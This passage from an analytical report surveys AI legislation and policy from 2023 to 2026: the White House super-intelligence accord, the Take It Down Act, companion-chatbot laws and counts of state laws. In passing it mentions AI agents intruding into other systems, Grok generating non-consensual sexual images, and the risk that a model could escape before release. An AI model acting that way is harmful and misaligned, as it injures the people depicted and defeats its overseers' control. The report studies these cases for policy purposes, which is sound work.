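On 29 September, two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks:

- internal controls on models during training and deployment, including controls to stop them hacking other systems;
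- an internal team to make sure that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports.

The Accord covers more than the pledges Biden obtained in 2023. Those focused on testing before release, while the new controls are meant to cover internal tests, where many of the 2026 incidents happened. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. It lets the companies choose their own auditors and does not require them to report anything to the government. The heads of Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the 2023 pledges, attended the meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that many developers already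 had internal safety teams. It also sees the Accord as a step away from the June order, under which the government itself would examine new models.

If that reading is right, the White House responded to greater public alarm with a weaker measure. In June, when few voters were demanding action, officials obtained access to models before release. By late September, the incidents had been in the news for two months and an election was five weeks away, but the administration settled for the companies' promise to police themselves. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes lawmakers under growing pressure from voters to slow AI down. That pressure may help explain why Trump wanted a public ceremony, but it does not seem to have influenced the terms, which resembled what several signatories had already proposed or begun to do.

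On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about the start of February 2027). The force's charter treats industry as mainly responsible for managing risk and limits the force's proposals on incident response to existing legal powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

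### Talks with China

Trump's government used competition with China as an argument against rules at home while it negotiated with China over the same risks. After Trump met Xi Jinping in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The bipartisan House Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) had written to Trump on 24 September asking for U.S.-Chinese coordination on testing and incident reporting. The two governments agreed on something similar, but the caucus sent its letter when the leaders were already meeting, so the letter is unlikely to have put the subject on their agenda.

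In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The evidence for the wider agreement is Bessent's account of a conversation, and the Chinese state news agency reported only a general wish to keep AI under human control. An incident channel could be useful in a crisis, but neither government committed to restricting what its companies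 build.

### The House caucus and the state of binding law

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, three House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with no power to advance bills. They promised to draft and endorse legislation and to bring in developers and experts to brief Congress after serious incidents. In a press release from Rep. George Whitesides' office, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), they cited the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions as the reason the caucus was needed. Their explanation is better evidence of influence than timing alone, though legislators choose the most persuasive reason for a press release.

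Seven of the 26 founding members were Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers this notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Including the co-chairs, the caucus had 29 of the House's 435 members. Six of them had signed the September letter, and several others had worked on AI for years. The incidents may have done more to organise legislators who already cared about the subject than to win over those who did not.

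Congress had passed no federal statute on frontier AI safety by early December 2026. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined AI bill in December. Lau and colleagues report that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill to make it stricter, and Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Democrats had just won both chambers in the midterms and were promising to investigate AI companies from January, but their leaders had not decided which committee would handle AI.

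No other national government appears to have responded to the incidents with a binding law on frontier developers either. The EU and South Korea already had such laws, but had passed them in 2024, before Mythos and the Hugging Face breach. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models a few weeks after the breach, but the AI Act had set that date two years earlier.

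## Stories of concrete harm against warnings of catastrophe

Congress passed no law on frontier AI safety in 2025 or 2026, but in April 2025 it voted almost unanimously to punish people who publish sexual deepfakes. Many campaigners conclude that identifiable victims get laws passed and that forecasts of disaster achieve little. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have nothing in their own lives to compare with extinction. It argues that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, and reports that a test of messages on 1,063 people supports this. Some of the researchers work for campaigning organisations, and the test measured how the public reacts to messages without examining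 whether those reactions lead to legislation.

People who call a harm concrete usually mean that it has a named victim, has already happened, is clearly somebody's fault, and could be remedied with little sacrifice. These features don't always occur together. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a facial recognition error. He is a named victim of a past harm with a clear wrongdoer, but a ban on the software would take away a tool the police value. When a law follows a case that has all four features, it is impossible to tell from the case alone which of them mattered.

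### Schoolgirls, a singer and the Take It Down Act

On 2 October 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old from Aledo, Texas, learned from a friend that fake nude pictures of her were on social media. A teenager had used AI to make them from an innocent Instagram photo, according to FOX 4's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes new legislation*. The same month, Francesca Mani found out that boys at her New Jersey high school had made similar pictures of girls there. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, where one had tens of millions of views before the company removed it.

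Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. Berry and Mani testified at a hearing in Dallas on 26 June. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 118-731* (2024) lists Cruz as the only senator present, so the hearing could have done little to persuade other senators directly, but it got the girls' accounts into the news.

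Cruz then tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, blocked it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz’s Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*. The Senate passed the bill on 3 December, The Dallas Express reported, but the House did not vote before that Congress ended, so the sponsors had to start again. The second Senate vote, on 13 February 2025, was also unanimous, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act the next bipartisan US federal privacy, AI law*. By then Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee. At a roundtable with victims in March, Melania Trump, the president's wife, urged the House to pass the bill. The House passed it on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, according to the committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump’s Desk*, and the president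 signed it on 19 May.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum prison sentence for publication is two years if the victim is an adult and three if a minor. Websites and apps that host users' content had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for victims to request removal. They must remove the images within 48 hours of a request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that the removal clause, unlike the criminal ones, does not mention "digital forgeries". A court could therefore read it as covering only real images, although the Act's definitions suggest otherwise.

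Cruz said the "relentless advocacy" of Berry, Mani and two other people had made the law possible, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Sponsors like to credit victims, so this is weak evidence. The text of the law is better evidence. It includes the SHIELD Act, an earlier bill by Klobuchar and the Texas Republican John Cornyn that the Senate passed in July 2024, according to *Bipartisan Klobuchar Bill to Protect Online Privacy and Combat Explicit Deepfakes*, from Klobuchar's office. States had also been passing laws on such images for more than a decade. So a proposal for the criminal part already existed, much as Kingdon would expect. The 48-hour rule is easier to trace to the girls, since Cruz has said that Snapchat left the pictures of Berry up for almost nine months, until his office intervened.

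The case of the most famous victim, Taylor Swift, had less effect. Days after the images of her spread, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it unanimously in July 2024, but it died in the House. Both this bill and the Take It Down Act had sympathetic victims and obvious wrongdoers. The clearest advantages of the Take It Down Act were the support of a committee chairman and the First Lady.

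### Teenagers and companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October. Three months later Steve Padilla, a Democrat in the California Senate, introduced SB 243, and Garcia testified for it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. About two weeks later the Assembly passed SB 243 59 to 1, and the Senate approved the final text 33 to 3. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

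Raine's case came too late to have prompted the bill, and the final margins were so large that the bill would probably have passed without it. Setzer's case fits the dates much better, and his mother took part in the campaign, which directly links his death to the law.

SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Before the final votes, legislators removed a ban on rewards at unpredictable intervals, which keep people coming back, and a requirement to track how often chatbots brought up suicide themselves. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support.

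Newsom vetoed the LEAD for Kids Act on the same day he signed SB 243. The act would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom said it might amount to a complete ban for minors. The same deaths prompted both bills, and the legislature passed both in the same session, so the deaths don't explain why only one became law. The vetoed bill would have cost the companies much more. Its backers then turned it into a ballot initiative.

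Other states followed in 2026. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up lobby group Engine, reports at least a dozen new chatbot laws that year. Washington's law, like California's, requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human and to respond to users who express thoughts of self-harm. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* (2026) attributes much of the turn towards chatbots to existing concern about children's safety online. If so, there were already advocates, sympathetic legislators and years of argument over social media when the deaths became known. Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, but a year later no chatbot bill had become federal law.

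### Grok and the European ban

At the end of December 2025, users of X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and the results appeared publicly on the site. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Some victims spoke out, including Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Elon Musk and sued his company xAI. But most victims were not publicly named, and the scale of the abuse received more coverage than any one person's story.

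About six weeks before the scandal, the European Commission had proposed its Digital Omnibus, the package that delayed parts of the AI Act, without a ban on such tools. In March 2026 the Council and the Parliament both added one to their positions, the Parliament by 569 votes to 45, and the final law included it. Since 2 December 2026, the law has barred companies from offering AI systems in the EU for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, or systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use.

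This is the clearest of the three cases because the legislative texts from before and after the Grok scandal differ on this point. A 2024 directive already required EU member states to make sharing the images a crime by June 2027. The scandal shifted attention from the person who shares an image to the company whose product makes it. The timing also helped, because the AI Act was already open for amendment.

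### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harm

Some critics say that catastrophic warnings are worse than ineffective, because they distract people from harms such as biased software and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about existential risk, five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, with p-values adjusted for the large number of hypotheses in the study.

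| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability for immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
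| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If the headlines distracted people, their effects on immediate harm should be negative. Only one effect was negative, the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, and it did not recur. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the Study 3 result, calculated from its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, is about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a drop that large. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence that the headlines do not distract individual readers, at least immediately after they have read a few.

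A committee, unlike a reader, must take time from one subject to give it to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention as an open question. The evidence from governments is mixed. Britain's AI institute dropped its work on bias in 2025 and kept its work on severe risks, which looks like crowding out, though a change of political priorities would also explain it. In California, by contrast, Newsom signed both a frontier safety law and SB 243 within two weeks.

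Warnings of catastrophe may also have made up a smaller share of the news than either side assumes. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from English-language news published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, ahead only of environmental risk.

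### Frames before and after a law

In *Policy Diffusion*, a much-cited study of smoking bans, Gilardi, Shipan and Wueest (2018; final version 2021) asked whether bans that states had already adopted predicted how newspapers elsewhere framed the issue. They sorted 52,675 paragraphs, published in 49 newspapers between 1996 and 2013, into twelve topics. For each state, they measured how many of the states it usually follows had already passed a ban. They did not test the reverse relationship, so the study doesn't show whether laws are more likely to pass when people discuss an issue in concrete terms.

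As more of those states adopted bans, newspapers wrote less about the feared harm to bars and restaurants, which had mostly not occurred, and more about casinos and enforcement, where problems had appeared. The share of coverage about health and personal freedom hardly changed. Gilardi and colleagues make no causal claim, and by "concrete" they mean the practical effects of a policy, not harm to victims. Still, their results suggest that concrete talk about AI could be a result of legislation as well as a cause. Debate about chatbots may have become more practical in 2026 partly because California and New York already had laws to discuss.

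In *Targeted for Diffusion*, Boushey (2016) coded newspaper coverage of 44 criminal justice policies and tested whether electoral pressure leads states to copy those that fit popular stereotypes about who deserves help and who deserves punishment. If AI laws spread this way, a schoolgirl and the person who posts a fake picture of her would fit those stereotypes more easily than a wrongly arrested man would.

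A story without a victim can also hold legislators' attention. In their email experiment, Schiff and Schiff told one story about Williams's arrest and another about growing competition between the United States and China, and the emails about ethics had no advantage over those about competition.

### The price of the remedy

The vetoed California bill suggests a rival explanation, that bills pass when they place little burden on industry and that victims' stories matter little to the outcome. The Take It Down Act fits this explanation well. More than 120 organisations backed it, including Meta, Google, Snap, TikTok, X, Amazon and Microsoft, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cruz and Klobuchar’s Bipartisan TAKE IT DOWN Act Clears House Committee*. Large platforms already handled removal requests, and the Act protects them from liability if they remove a lawful image in good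 faith. Much of the burden falls on users. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service object that people cannot challenge the removal of their lawful images.

Vivid harms have had less effect on policy when the remedies are expensive. Williams told his story to a House subcommittee in 2021, but Congress has not limited police use of facial recognition. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on an algorithm's risk scores, and the government resigned over this in 2021. The EU's AI Act set requirements for systems that decide who gets public benefits, but the Omnibus that banned sexual deepfake tools also postponed those requirements.

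The table compares seven measures. The entries on cost are rough judgements.

| Measure | Named victim | Past harm | Clear wrongdoer | Cheap for industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Law, 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Died in the House, 2024 |
| SB 243 | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Mostly | Law, 2025 |
| LEAD for Kids Act | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Vetoed, 2025 |
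| EU ban on sexual deepfake tools | A few | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most firms | Law, 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Law, but delayed |
| California's frontier law (SB 53) | No | No | No | Mostly | Law, 2025 |

Cost matches the outcome better than any other column. Research on other laws is consistent with this. Volden and Makse, in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations*, found that policies' features, including their complexity and fit with past practice, affected how 27 criminal justice policies spread among American states. But seven hand-picked cases prove little, and cost is partly a result of the politics. SB 243 became cheap because legislators removed its more demanding clauses. Companies may also have endorsed the Take It Down Act because opposing Berry and Mani in public would have looked terrible. If so, the victims reduced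 the companies' resistance, which the cost explanation treats as fixed.

Low cost also doesn't explain why legislators took up these problems, since they ignore many cheap bills. Most likely, victims get a problem onto the agenda and help to choose the remedy, while cost largely determines how much of the remedy survives. The Hugging Face breach also fits this explanation. It had a named victim and a clear source, but by December 2026 it had led only to inquiries and promises, not a statute.

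Frontier safety laws are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that lawmakers need victims before they act. California, New York and Illinois all passed one without a death or disaster to point to. Large developers could accept these laws, which mostly require them to publish and follow their own safety plans and to report serious incidents. Engine reports that OpenAI, which had opposed similar bills, endorsed the one in Illinois and described it as a way for a few large states to set a national standard. The Illinois law also requires outside audits from 2028, so a company will sometimes accept a real burden in return for uniform rules.

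## Which AI risks became law, 2023 to 2026

If victims put a problem on the agenda and cost determines how much of the remedy becomes law, most AI laws should deal with visible abuses that companies can stop cheaply. US state laws broadly fit this expectation. States enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, up from 99 in 2024, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. Sixty-seven of the 2025 laws restricted deepfakes. Only 28 put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI systems, and most of those covered a single industry or use.

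### How many state laws there are

Other trackers give different totals for 2025. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports 159 AI laws, counted by the center Brennen directs at New York University (NYU). *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the number at about 100. The Transparency Coalition (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for AI rules, had found 73 by late October.

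| Tracker | 2024 | 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 99 | 144 | Laws related to AI, defined broadly |
| Stanford HAI | 131 | 150 | Laws whose final text includes "artificial intelligence" |
| NYU | – | 159 | AI laws, with 37 data-centre laws counted separately |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | – | about 100 | New AI laws in 38 states |
| Transparency Coalition | – | 73 | Laws signed by late October in 27 states |

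Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI law. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) includes study groups, budget items, driverless vehicles and facial recognition in its definition. Stanford HAI searches for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would miss a facial recognition law that never used it. Totals also depend on when the count is taken and how laws are assigned to years. MultiState's total was 136 in late November 2025, and it included two Virginia laws signed in 2024 because they belonged to the 2025 session. The choice of tracker also affects how fast legislation seems to be growing. MultiState's figures rose by 45 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and Stanford HAI's by 15 per cent.

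NYU counted 109 state AI laws passed in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. States passed another 38 in the second half of 2025, and if they do the same in 2026, the full-year total will be 147. This projection could easily be wrong by a dozen or more, since California signed a large group of AI laws in September. The laws also came from fewer states, 29 by July 2026 compared with 39 a year earlier. But nearly every state with a 2026 session considered an AI bill, according to Jones (2026) in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*.

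The bills legislators introduced differed in focus from the laws they passed. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that public-sector governance was the most common theme among bills introduced that year, with 223 bills. In MultiState's November list of enacted laws, only 19 placed duties solely on public bodies, while 65 dealt with deepfakes.

### The law by type of risk

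The table gives the position in early December 2026 in the US, the EU, South Korea and Italy.

| Risk | Where it is law | Main duty | Who enforces it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Most US states; US federal law; EU; Italy | Do not publish them. US platforms must remove intimate images on request. EU firms may not offer tools for making them. | Prosecutors; Federal Trade Commission; national regulators in the EU | Yes |
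| Electoral deepfakes | About half of US states; EU | Label deceptive fakes or, in some states, do not publish them near an election | Prosecutors, election officials or candidates; national regulators in the EU | Mostly, but a court struck down two California laws |
| Children and chatbots | At least 15 US states; EU in part | Say that the chatbot is a machine; respond to talk of self-harm | Mainly state attorneys general; users can sue in California | Partly. New York's stricter law starts in January 2027. |
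| Discrimination in automated decisions | Colorado, Illinois, Texas; EU; South Korea | Varies from a ban on deliberate discrimination to risk checks and human oversight | State attorneys general and civil rights agencies; national regulators | Illinois, Texas and South Korea: yes. Colorado: January 2027. EU: December 2027. |
| Labelling | California and other states; EU; South Korea | Mark AI-generated content | State attorneys general; national regulators | Mostly, with extra time for some existing systems in the EU |
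| Health care | Many US states; EU; South Korea | Do not let AI alone refuse insurance cover; do not present AI as a clinician | Insurance regulators and licensing boards; national regulators | US states: mostly. EU medical devices: August 2028. |
| Employment | Illinois, California, Colorado, Connecticut; EU; Italy | Tell workers about AI; do not dismiss them on software's word alone | Labour and civil rights agencies; national regulators | Illinois and Italy: yes. California's newest law and Colorado's: 2027. EU: mostly December 2027. |
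| Catastrophic misuse | California, New York, Illinois; EU; South Korea | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents; in the EU, also test models and reduce risks | State attorneys general; European Commission; South Korean science ministry | California, EU and South Korea: yes. New York: January 2027. Illinois audits: 2028. |
| Loss of human control | The same laws as for catastrophic misuse | The same duties, which treat loss of control as one severe risk among several | The same bodies | The same dates |

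Most deepfake laws punish the person who makes or shares an image, so they place little burden on AI companies. A few states also regulate online services. Texas gives apps and websites 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request, and California has made services liable if they knowingly help deepfake pornography sites to operate. MultiState counts sexual and electoral deepfakes together, so its total doesn't show which kind concerned legislators more. Laws on election deepfakes are easier to challenge because they restrict political speech, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's.

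By Brennen's account, companion chatbots became the most active subject in 2026. States had passed 14 laws on them by July, and more of those states were under full Republican than full Democratic control. The first such laws mostly required warnings and a procedure for users in crisis. New York's new law also regulates product design. It lists a dozen features that companies may not use with children, including flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot is a real person with emotions, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. California's SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits of chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

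Laws against discrimination became weaker over the same period. Colorado's 2024 act would have required safeguards against discrimination by AI in hiring, housing and medical care, but the legislature postponed it and then scaled it back before it took effect. Texas bans deliberate discrimination with AI, but unequal results alone are not enough to prove it. Brennen describes the near total collapse of broad protections. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm, instead sees a second generation of employment laws that make companies show their software does not discriminate. Some of these duties exist, but the firm sells compliance advice to employers and has a reason to stress them. Brennen's description fits the record better for laws that apply across the whole economy.

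The health care laws often bar software from making certain decisions alone. Republican-led states such as Iowa and Democratic-led states such as Washington passed at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI in the first half of 2026. California's No Robo Bosses Act applies a similar rule to discipline and dismissal. An insurer or employer can usually comply by adding a human reviewer, which is easier than proving that a system treats everyone fairly. How much this protects people depends on whether the reviewer does more than approve the software's answer.

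California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 address the most severe risks and apply to developers of very large models. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) notes that New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. California requires developers to send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This requirement is relevant to loss of control because a model could escape before its developer releases it. Neither these state laws nor the EU's requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model.

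### National laws in the United States, South Korea, Italy and Japan

Stanford HAI counts 25 AI-related federal laws passed in the United States between 2016 and 2025, more than in any other G20 country. None is a general AI law. Of the 25, the Take It Down Act most clearly penalises private people and companies for a harmful use of AI.

South Korea, second with 17, does have a general law. Its Framework Act supports the industry and sets duties for companies. Providers must label AI-generated content, and must manage risks and provide human oversight for "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending and medical care. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

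In September 2025, Italy passed Law 132, the first national AI law in an EU member state. It supplements the EU's AI Act with details and some rules of its own. Spreading a harmful deepfake without the subject's consent is punishable by up to five years in prison, employers who use AI must tell their workers, and doctors remain responsible for medical decisions.

Japan's AI act, also from 2025, is mainly meant to promote the technology. It requires the government to write a national AI plan and sets up a headquarters under the prime minister. Businesses are expected to cooperate but face no penalties if they refuse.

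### Why counting laws is a poor measure of regulation

Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) warns that one broad law can matter more than many narrow ones. Oregon's HB 2748 and Colorado's 2024 act each add one to a count of laws, but Oregon's is much narrower. It bars anything that is not human from using certain nursing titles, so a chatbot can comply by using a different title. Colorado's act, as first passed, covered employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and the companies that supplied their software.

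The number of AI laws can rise while regulation gets weaker. Colorado's original act, the law that delayed it and the law that scaled it back are three separate statutes. MultiState's list for 2025 also includes a Utah law that mainly postponed the expiry of an earlier one.

Counts also don't measure penalties. The EU's maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is hundreds of times South Korea's. Counts leave out older laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, too. States that sued AI companies over harmful chatbots, or took action over the intrusions by AI agents, have generally relied on ordinary consumer protection law, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The first state enforcement team devoted to AI appears to be New York's, which was not set up until November 2026.

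These weaknesses let both sides of a political argument choose a convenient number. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills as evidence of a confusing patchwork. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) replied that only 26 of the laws passed in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. The second number better reflects what companies must do, since most bills fail, but it still gives a law on nursing titles the same weight as one on frontier safety plans.

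### How the law compares with news and public concern

In the news study by Allaham and colleagues, societal risks ranked first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and cognitive risks, all ahead of existential risk. The study's data end in October 2024, and its categories do not exactly match those of the law trackers. In the exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but this does not show which risks the public prioritised in 2026. Candidates' campaign topics are a rough substitute. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) says candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's safety.

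The gap between the law and these concerns is largest on jobs. Nearly all the employment laws deal with software that selects, monitors or dismisses workers, and they do little for workers replaced by AI. Connecticut's new rule on AI and layoffs comes closest, but it requires only disclosure, which does not prevent job losses. Laws to slow automation or pay for its effects would be much more expensive, which may be why legislators have mostly studied the problem instead.

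Rights-related risks, including discrimination, ranked second in the news, yet broad protections against biased decisions shrank more than any other part of state AI law. Unsafe content ranked third, but deepfakes alone accounted for almost half of the state AI laws passed in 2025. Both mismatches fit the idea that the cost of a remedy affects what becomes law, though the news categories are too broad to test it properly.

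Existential risk had a small share of news coverage and was not among the main campaign themes that WilmerHale lists. It also seems to be a low legal priority judging by the number of laws, since only three states have laws on frontier safety. It ranks much higher judging by what the laws contain, because those laws, together with the EU's and South Korea's, cover the developers of the most capable models. Voters' worries alone would probably not have produced that result, which suggests that specialists and companies had an unusually large influence on this part of the law.

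On children and data centres, the law is closer to what candidates said voters wanted. By July 2026 states had passed 28 data-centre laws, many of which gave them more control over data-centre projects. Environmental risk had nevertheless ranked last in the earlier news data. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had named child safety and data-centre infrastructure among the subjects that states could still regulate. Brennen thinks both would have attracted attention anyway, but that the exemption may have made legislators less afraid to act on them. Some of the apparent match between public concern and state law may therefore be due to the federal exemption.

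## Why US states legislated first

California, New York and Illinois passed frontier safety laws while Congress did not, and in all three states Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. Public worry about AI cannot explain why these states acted before Congress, because the same voters elect both. Greater worry in some states than in others might explain why California acted and Florida did not, but worry was not confined to the three states that passed laws. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent of Americans favoured compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if they slowed development.

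### What makes a state capital different

A federal AI bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Where one party runs a state, a sponsor mainly has to persuade that party's leaders and the governor. The governor's veto is still a strong obstacle, and much of the bargaining over frontier AI bills was with governors.

Deadlines also force legislators and governors to decide on bills. Illinois legislators announced SB 315, their frontier AI bill, on 13 May 2026 (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*), and it became law less than eight weeks later. California's legislature passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on 31 August, the last day of its session. Governor Gavin Newsom then had 30 days to sign or veto them, or they would become law without his signature (Mondaq). But bills also fail when they miss deadlines,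 and California's legislature sits for most of the year, so short sessions explain state lawmaking in general better than they explain frontier laws.

The lack of a federal law gave state politicians a reason to act and a chance to be noticed. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation. According to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, Newsom said in September 2026 that California had to do much more "in the absence of federal leadership", while leaving open a run for president. Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who sponsored the California and New York frontier bills, both launched campaigns for Congress in October 2025. But ambition does not always lead politicians to support regulation. Newsom already had national prospects in 2024, when he vetoed Wiener's first bill.

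The best statistical comparison of the states covers an earlier period. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. It estimates how economic and political conditions changed the odds that a state would adopt an AI law in a given year. Adoption was less likely when unemployment was high, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of losing work to machines had pushed legislatures to act. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoided the subject in hard times because voters associated AI with lost jobs.

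Full Democratic control was associated with more adoption, but only at the 10 per cent significance level. The result is weak enough that Jacobson and colleagues summarise the same study as finding that party control did not appear to explain adoption. The average ideology of the legislature and the state's vote for Donald Trump made no significant difference. With only 27 laws, the study could easily have missed real effects. It also had no direct measure of how worried each state's public was, so it cannot rule out the simple explanation.

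State reports on AI give that explanation little support. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and analysed the reports that 18 of them had published. The reports consistently emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, and often discussed the risks only briefly. A legislature can still pass a law its study committee did not ask for, but the reports do not suggest that frightened voters were putting pressure on state governments.

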